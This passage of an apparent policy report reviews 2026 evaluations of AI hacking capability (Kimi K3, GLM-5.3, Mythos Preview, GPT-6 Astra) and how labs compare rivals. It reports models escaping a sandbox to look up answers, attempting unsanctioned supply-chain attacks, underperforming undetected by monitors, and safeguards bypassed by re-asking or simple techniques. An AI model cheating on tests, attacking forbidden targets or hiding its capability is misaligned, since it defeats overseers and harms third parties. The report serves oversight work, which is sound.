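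AISI also said its results did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.2 had caught up with a model from before that jump. The lag would grow if open-weight developers took longer to make the next step, and defenders would have very little warning if the developers made it faster.

AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. The models' safeguards hardly affected the results. V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

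### Kimi K3 on ExploitBench

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), which gave governments and network defenders a few days' warning before the weights were due.

The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. According to CAISI's earlier account, a model gets a version of V8 that has the flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can.

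A model earns points for each stage of an attack it completes. It first gets V8 to run the faulty code and crash. In later stages, it gains the ability to read and write parts of the computer's memory that should be out of reach, and then to control the order in which the program runs its instructions. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, where the model can make the target run any code it chooses.

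CAISI scores 16 such achievements, called flags, for each flaw. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The strongest American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That is about five flags per flaw for K3, four for GLM-5.2 and 12 for the American models.

K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, so its 32% score does not mean that 32% of its attacks succeeded. The strongest models achieved it on 20 flaws on average. For an attacker who wants to take over a computer, this difference matters more than the difference in scores.

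Zero successes on 41 flaws also doesn't prove that K3 can never fully succeed. If K3 had a 5% chance of full success on each flaw, it would still fail on all 41 about 12% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who could make hundreds of attempts might succeed. The result does rule out a success rate close to that of the strongest models.

GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% in CAISI's July report to 24.4% in the joint assessment, and the agencies don't explain why. The 3-point change is small, but it is more than a quarter of K3's lead over GLM-5.2, so a model's score on the same benchmark can vary noticeably between tests.

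### Kimi K3 on The Last Ones

K3 came closer to American models on the cyber range. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

That one success raised K3's average, and in the other nine attempts it reached only about step 15. But an attacker may care more about succeeding once than about the average. If K3 has a 10% chance of completing the attack each time, it has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 22. With only one success in ten attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

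UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it network access. Four publicly available closed models had already completed the cyber range, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a real company's network. It has no human defenders and no software to block the attack, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The designers also made sure that a route to the end exists.

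### Limits of the comparison

Each attempt on the range ended after the model had used 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. K3 might have got further with a higher limit, and an attacker could probably afford one, since AISI estimated that 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. AISI has also found that raising such limits changes how capable models appear. In its study of the cyber lag, however, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same closed models when AISI raised the limit for the short tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. A higher limit might therefore improve K3's results without bringing it closer to the American models, whose results could also improve.

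UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of tests on K3 because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". For GLM-5.2, CAISI had installed the weights on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the model was working properly. The agencies describe no such check for K3. If the setup made K3 perform worse than it should, the assessment would have underestimated the model's capabilities.

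K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores combine several tests. This could bias the result in either direction. In CAISI's July report, Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but behind it on CTF-Archive-Diamond, so using only one of those tests would have determined which model ranked higher. The agencies gave K3 a wider margin of error, but it accounts only for the small number of tasks, not for the possibility that K3 is better or worse at kinds of hacking that ExploitBench leaves out.

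The agencies also tested the American models without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have, such as filters that block dangerous requests. This was the right choice for comparing abilities. K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

But the comparison doesn't show which model would help a criminal most. Suppose, using invented figures, that a closed model completes an attack 65% of the time without filters, and its filters stop 95% of attempts. A criminal with an ordinary account would succeed about 3% of the time. With K3 at 10%, he would succeed about three times as often, even though K3 is a much weaker model.

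### Did either model cross a company's threshold?

The agencies did not judge either model against a company's policy. OpenAI's framework is the natural one to apply, because its competitor clause covers cyberattacks. Under that framework, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in attacks.

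K3's results don't establish either. It completed a full attack, but on a network with no defenders. On ExploitBench it was given the flaw and the patch, so it didn't have to find the flaw itself, and it never built an exploit that took full control. Neither result comes close to showing Critical ability, which requires finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems.

OpenAI could still argue indirectly that both models, which are open-weight and have weak safeguards, had reached the High threshold by the end of July. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February, and AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as that model on AISI's short tasks. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the two tests that the agencies gave to both models.

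The argument is too weak to justify lowering safeguards. OpenAI applied the label to GPT-5.3-Codex only as a precaution. OpenAI's definition refers to complete attacks, but AISI compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.3-Codex only on short tasks. GLM-5.2 got only about a third of the way through The Last Ones. The argument could still justify a warning to network defenders, which requires much less certainty.

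OpenAI could more easily show that the models' safeguards were weaker than its own, because both models attempted offensive tasks when the evaluators asked.

### The August update and later tests

UK AISI and CAISI updated their assessment of K3 on 12 August without saying what they had changed. The main ExploitBench results appear to be the same, because The Decoder's July report on the first version gave the same scores for K3 and GLM-5.2 and the same counts of successful code execution. The updated assessment still refers to the release of the weights as a future event, so the agencies had probably not added a test of the released model.

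TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot released the weights. AISI had planned to test them the same way as GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, which would have shown how far K3 trailed on a much wider range of hacking tasks. AISI does not list such a test among its later publications.

An American company, Frontier Security, tested the public version of K3 on defensive tasks in August. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that the test environment accidentally let K3 reach the internet, where it looked up the answers. A tester who missed this would have credited K3 with skills it hadn't used. Other models have cheated too. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

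Anthropic later included K3 in one of its private tests, though it was mainly interested in another model. The test required models to take control of a program's instructions, and K3 scored 0%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. This is consistent with K3's earlier failure to execute code on ExploitBench and makes it less likely that the failure was just bad luck.

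### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two months after GLM-5.2, and this time published cyber scores. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had given the model controlled practice at finding flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But it scored below both on ExploitBench, which requires a model to exploit the flaws.

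Anthropic ran its own tests on the released GLM-5.3. In late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. It also cited a CAISI assessment, published on 17 September, that found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 100 tasks from Anthropic's private test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6%, according to Tom's Hardware.

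These results put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced that model. That lag is at the short end of AISI's range, though AISI had been careful not to predict that open-weight developers would match the jump in April. The results don't show that GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best American models. It succeeded in 50 attempts, or 12%, while the strongest models in the July assessment succeeded on 20 of 41 flaws, or 49%. The two tests may have used different settings, but that alone probably wouldn't explain such a large gap.

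The evidence that GLM-5.3 reached High is stronger than the evidence for K3. Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into a working attack, whereas ExploitBench supplies the flaws. But the researchers took part in that work, so it doesn't show that the model automated the whole process. Kumari reports Anthropic's view that the model had "crossed an important threshold", but this can't refer to a capability threshold in Anthropic's policy, which has no formal one for cyberattacks.

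Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding. Outsiders can check much of it because GLM-5.3's weights and ExploitBench are public, but they can't repeat Anthropic's private test. The figures also don't measure how hard GLM-5.3 is for an ordinary criminal to use. Tom's Hardware notes that running it at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power.

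### How the labs responded

No lab appears to have cited the assessments of GLM-5.2 or K3 as a reason for changing its safeguards. Anthropic's Jack Clark discussed AISI's study in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), but only as news. Anthropic used its own results on GLM-5.3 to warn about the spread of hacking tools, and did not propose weaker safeguards for Claude. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open-weight models with leading cyber skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

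Z.ai changed its release plans because of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities, at first holding back the weights and giving access only to selected security partners. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, who believed no Chinese lab had publicly delayed releasing a model's weights for safety reasons before. Z.ai also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work.

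After a two-week delay, Z.ai published the weights under a licence that lets anyone modify and redistribute them. Anyone running the model themselves could then leave out the screening and monitoring.

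## Outside checks on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and look for its limits, but some of the boldest claims about hacking in 2026 concerned closed models, which competitors can't download. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and limited access to it. In September, OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Rivals had to judge the claims about both models from what the developers published and what a few outside testers found.

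### Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, a group of technology companies that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* summarises Anthropic's claims that the model had by itself found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the program's makers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said these included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, for which the model had also built a working attack that gave an outsider complete control of the machine.

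Other researchers could study the flaws that Anthropic described, but they could not check the total number of flaws, which was in the thousands, unless Anthropic published the rest. Publishing those flaws before they were fixed would have helped attackers.

According to *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, governments wanted independent verification. AISI got early access to Mythos Preview. AISI had run the same kinds of hacking test since 2023, so it could compare the model with earlier ones.

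### AISI's tests

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated network attack that AISI later used to test Kimi K3. It failed Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts, so the result didn't show whether it could attack industrial equipment.

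AISI soon tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | The Last Ones, completed attempts | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 at first, later 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The first figure for GPT-5.5 comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Shah (2026) quotes the results for the newer Mythos Preview in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

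With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as three successes against six would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer version had improved, because no model had completed it before.

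The April version averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it neared the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) read the report as support for Anthropic's claims and repeated another writer's observation that results kept improving with more spending. An attacker with a larger budget than AISI's might therefore have got further.

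AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody gave it access. As with Kimi K3, the simulation couldn't show whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI's published tests made Anthropic's general claim more believable, but they used prepared targets and so couldn't confirm the thousands of zero-days Anthropic reported.

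The results for GPT-5.5 made Mythos Preview look less unusual. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's comparable model was generally available. But Digital Watch reports that AISI warned its controlled tests don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can access.

AISI saw the new hacking skills as partly a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a rival's model can become dangerous in this area without its developer intending it, and a company's silence about hacking is no reassurance. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that both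 models substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though AISI couldn't tell whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

### AISLE's test of small open models

Fort founded AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. Soon after Anthropic's announcement, AISLE extracted the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight.

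All eight models that AISLE tried on the FreeBSD code found the flaw, including OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model, which cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. The larger gpt-oss model identified the full chain of errors behind it, but most of the others missed important parts, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B labeled the code "robust".

Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security lies more in the system around the model than in the model itself. Cheap models could search everywhere, and software and experts could sort through what they found. AISLE had some evidence for this, having used a range of models to find more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed, including 15 in OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses for encryption.

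The test supports a narrower claim. The models received the faulty function, sometimes with a hint about what to consider, and answered a single question. They couldn't run code or try anything out. Fort acknowledges these limits and calls the results an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. When AISLE asked how to get round a practical obstacle in the FreeBSD attack, no model proposed the method Mythos Preview had used. Several suggested other approaches, but AISLE didn't test them.

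### Finding a flaw without being shown it

A reader of AISLE's post gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran the check more thoroughly. The models it tested found the real flaw in all 20 runs on the original code but wrongly reported one in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired code. Only the larger gpt-oss model was right every time, and it had raised a false alarm on a different, simpler piece of safe code.

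False alarms matter little when somebody has already picked out the faulty function, but they can make a search through a whole program useless. Suppose one of a program's 10,000 functions has a serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw but wrongly flags 68% of safe functions (13 in 19) would produce about 6,800 false alarms along with the one real flaw. Repaired code is unusually hard to judge because it looks so much like the faulty version, but even a 1% false alarm rate would leave about 100 reports to check.

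Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, ran a test closer to a real search. For *Needles and haystacks* (Semgrep, 2026), it gave five models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Qwen 3.6 Plus) the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find a vulnerability. Each model had eight attempts at each file. The models named the right function as their main finding in only three of the 80 attempts, and none of those three answers explained the flaw completely.

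The models did far better when Semgrep gave them only the faulty function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini all identified the FreeBSD flaw in every attempt, though Gemini missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times. R1-0528 once described the OpenBSD flaw correctly and then labeled the code safe.

Semgrep's test was still easier than searching a whole operating system, since somebody had chosen the right file. Semgrep also didn't run Mythos Preview, so the comparison with that model depends on Anthropic's account of how the model found the flaws and how many attempts it needed.

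A competitor would badly overestimate small open models if it took AISLE's test to mean that they had matched Mythos Preview. The test automated neither the discovery nor the exploitation of useful flaws, while OpenAI's High threshold, for example, covers models that automate both. Concluding instead that Mythos Preview was nothing special would ignore AISI's results, which came from complete attacks rather than selected code.

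People did overstate the study's findings in this way. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that public discussion often went far beyond what AISLE had claimed. The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, was much stronger than the article itself, which left open the possibility that Mythos Preview is better at building usable attacks.

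### The charge of marketing

The Decoder reported that critics accused Anthropic of fearmongering. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also saying that the model is very good. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, which were expensive for Anthropic but also introduced large technology companies to its product.

Anthropic's commercial motive doesn't make its claim false. AISI, which had no model to sell, found a real improvement on tests it had designed before it saw Mythos Preview. Fort had reason to dispute Anthropic's results because he headed a company with a competing product. He thought Anthropic had exaggerated how exclusive these abilities were, but he wrote that the kind of results it described were real.

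The critics have a stronger case when they question how exclusive the abilities were. Within weeks, AISI found GPT-5.5 comparable, and OpenAI offered it to the public with safeguards. This shows that another company could build such a model, but not that Anthropic was wrong to be cautious. The safety of a general release of Mythos Preview would have depended on how well Anthropic's safeguards held, which AISI's tests of ability couldn't show.

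AISLE, which had its own product to promote, later compared its public record with Anthropic's and claimed a tie in one round of FreeBSD fixes, with three flaws credited to each. A count of credited flaws is easy to check, but it is weak evidence of how much of the work a model did alone.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's announcement about Astra on 7 August was precautionary. The company had concluded only the night before, after a few days of evaluations and advice from experts, that it could not rule out Critical ability. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred to "preliminary evidence". By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it published more detail in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

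A competitor should treat the August and September statements very differently. The August statement resembles the precautionary labels on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, while the September statement is a finding for which OpenAI published evidence.

OpenAI's evidence mostly concerns the first of its two conditions for Critical, which requires a model to produce, without human help, working attacks on zero-days in many hardened systems (those with extra protections against attack).

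| Test | Astra's result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, with 41 known browser flaws | 100% | Astra may have learned about some of the flaws in training |
| A newer version with 20 recent flaws | Took full control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI built and ran it |
| 22 targets modelled on parts of OpenAI's own systems | Broke 10, against 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI hasn't named the software |
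| A hardened browser | Built a complete attack in 29 hours, then adapted it to the official release in 12 more | The first version tested lacked some normal protections |
| A hardened operating system | Built a working attack within 12 hours | The attack needs an existing user account |

OpenAI doubts the perfect score. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI also gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts takes complete control. In July, the strongest models in the British and American tests took control using about half of the same flaws. A model with an independent 49% chance at each attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time, so the scoring rule might account for much of the apparent jump.

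The browser and operating-system tests are more convincing because the flaws were new. Astra could use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. OpenAI's experts supervised the tests for safety but could not give Astra ideas or steer its research. However, they intervened slightly in the browser test when they noticed the missing protections and asked Astra to adapt its attack.

OpenAI doesn't define "many", and it describes only these two targets in detail. It is withholding the targets' names while their makers fix the flaws. The makers can confirm that the flaws are real, but they can't tell from a bug report how much Astra did without help.

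Declaring the threshold met also had downsides for OpenAI, which delayed parts of Astra's development and restricted its most advanced cyber abilities at launch. The declaration was good publicity too, but a company that wanted only publicity could have avoided some of these delays and restrictions. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, accepts the Critical verdict but disputes several of OpenAI's claims about how well-behaved the model is.

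### What outside testers could confirm

Irregular, a company that tests the security of advanced AI systems, evaluated Astra with OpenAI before its release. Irregular's main test, FrontierCyber, uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by predicted difficulty.

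| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra found and exploited zero-days in widely used database software, a mobile phone and a browser component. The browser attack was incomplete because Irregular had switched off the sandbox, which isolates a compromised page from the rest of the computer. Irregular concluded that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

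That seems to contradict OpenAI's verdict, which concerns hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", but their tests also differed. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access, many assistants and more than a day on one browser, while Irregular kept it off the internet. If the extra effort explains the different results, OpenAI's is the better guide to what a well-equipped attacker could do.

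Irregular's negative result is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were only seven Elite challenges. A model with a 10% chance of solving each would fail all seven 48% of the time. The difficulty labels are imprecise too, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

An outside tester confirmed a large improvement and the discovery of real zero-days, but nobody outside OpenAI appears to have publicly confirmed that Astra meets the Critical definition. AISI lists no evaluation of Astra's hacking ability like its evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

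AISI tested Astra's behavior in simulations and reported in September that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI had found the opposite in its own test, where GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

The two tests used different situations, so both results may be right. Still, a competitor that read only OpenAI's launch post would have gotten a more flattering picture. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the post left out similar findings by independent testers, which OpenAI included in the system card.

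A competitor with an ordinary account would learn very little about what Astra can do and could easily miss a Critical capability. In OpenAI's test of building sample attacks, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a programme for verified defenders.

Low scores may mislead even testers who have better access. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without its monitors detecting it. Nothing suggests that Astra did this in the tests described here, but the finding makes its failures weaker evidence that it lacks a capability.

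### Different thresholds, same words

OpenAI said Astra was the first model it had designated Critical, and it gave no verdict on Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) described the rating more broadly, as "the first time any model has posed such a risk".

The public evidence doesn't settle whether Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of Critical in April. It would seem to satisfy the first condition if it did find and exploit zero-days by itself in every major operating system and browser. But AISI's results put the April version close to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI had rated none of its models before Astra above High, which suggests that Mythos Preview was below Critical. AISI's simulation lacked defenders, though, so it couldn't distinguish a High model from a Critical one.

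Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has no category for cyberattacks, and later versions haven't added a formal threshold. Anthropic could therefore treat Mythos Preview as extremely dangerous and restrict it without ever saying that it had crossed a cyber threshold. A reader who found no equivalent of OpenAI's announcement in Anthropic's documents might wrongly conclude that Mythos Preview was less capable than Astra.

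The table shows how a hypothetical model exactly as capable as Astra might fare under four companies' policies. The wording for Meta and Amazon dates from October 2025.

| Company | What the policy asks about cyberattacks | A model equal to Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Can it attack many hardened systems, or carry out a new kind of attack, without human guidance? | Critical |
| Anthropic | No formal threshold | No cyber classification |
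| Meta | Would it "uniquely enable" a catastrophe? | Perhaps not critical, because attackers could use Astra |
| Amazon | Does it give material help beyond existing tools? | Depends on whether Astra counts as an existing tool |

These differences are easy to miss because the labs use similar terms. OpenAI and Meta both call a level "critical", and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". If a lab says a rival model has "gone critical", the claim is unclear unless the lab also names the policy and the kind of harm.

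A testable claim also has to be about a specific version of the model. The newer Mythos Preview did better than the April version, and Astra with Daybreak Blue behaves very differently from Astra with ordinary safeguards. For example, others could test the claim that the April version of Mythos Preview, with no filters, met the first condition of OpenAI's Critical level.

A Critical rating in one area also doesn't imply a Critical rating in another. Astra scored below OpenAI's provisional thresholds for Critical capability on its four current biology tests. It also scored below the threshold for High capability in AI self-improvement on a test of fixing faults in research experiments. The self-improvement result matters to Anthropic because its commitments about competitors depend on automated research. OpenAI's announcement therefore gave Anthropic no good reason to think that a rival had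 a "highly capable" model as Anthropic's policy defines the term.

Even if OpenAI had correctly judged Mythos Preview to be Critical, it would have struggled to use its competitor clause. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public, so OpenAI could not easily have argued that Anthropic's safeguards were weaker.

### How competitors responded

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In May it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate version for security work, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The limited preview resembles Anthropic's decision to give defenders access first, but OpenAI had been working with defenders for years, and there is no evidence that Mythos Preview prompted it.

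OpenAI's worries about its own models led to the clearest changes to a release plan. In response to its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July and the early results for Astra, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks better. On one set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

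No competitor appears to have lowered its safeguards or changed a release because OpenAI declared Astra Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases of their models reaching real organisations' systems during tests, but it doesn't connect those cases with Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, said the industry had to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

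If that happens, OpenAI will have a financial reason to look closely at its rivals' safeguards. It estimates that its new internal monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored, and it expects Astra's public safeguards to interrupt some legitimate customers. A rival model that matched Astra without such protections would be cheaper to run and less annoying to use, and OpenAI's competitor clause might then allow it to relax its own safeguards.

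## Proposals that would let outsiders check a rival's model

OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. By then, regulators and companies had proposed several ways to find out. To help a lab judge a rival, a proposal has to show what the rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work, and it has to do so before the lab decides what to do about its own safeguards.

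### Reference models in the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. It normally expects a full risk assessment of each model, including tests by independent evaluators. A developer can do less if it shows that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model, which has to meet these conditions:

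- The reference model was on the market before the Code came out, or it has completed the Code's full process, with its risks judged acceptable and a report sent to the EU's AI Office.
- The developer making the comparison has sufficient visibility into the reference model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

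The new model must then score no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. It also can't have any known feature likely to raise the risk.

In principle, a competitor's model could qualify. The Code assumes that a developer has enough visibility into its own models and into any other model for which it has all the necessary information, including the parameters. A lab might therefore use a competitor's open-weight model, but it could hardly use a closed one unless the competitor shared information that companies normally keep secret. A model card would probably not be enough.

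The Code lets a developer rely on a reference model because that model is safe, whereas OpenAI's competitor clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards because a rival's model is dangerous. The main concern under the Code is therefore underestimating the reference model's risk, an error that could spread to later models, as under G42's policy. The Code calls for a safety margin to cover missing information and measurement errors, but it accepts reference models from before July 2025, which never had to go through its process.

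Williams and colleagues found that the Code is unclear about whether a developer may accept a risk because a competitor's model already poses the same one. The Code's reference-model rules cover a different question, which is when a developer may do less testing.

The Code does little to help a lab learn about a closed rival model. It requires a lab to have visibility into another model before making a comparison, but it gives competitors no right to obtain that visibility, and the full reports go to the AI Office.

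### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed in September that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to the idea, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised to give evaluators employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

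Evaluators from METR had arrived at Anthropic by mid-October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material.

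On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research; Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models. The table shows the main arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
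| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Enough for a narrow review |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring meant to catch it | Versions of the model saved during training, records of its work, and monitoring records |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Selected models, training data, test results and approved staff |
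| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI hasn't defined |

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

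Apollo Research can at least tell readers what it was unable to see, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms in more detail. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

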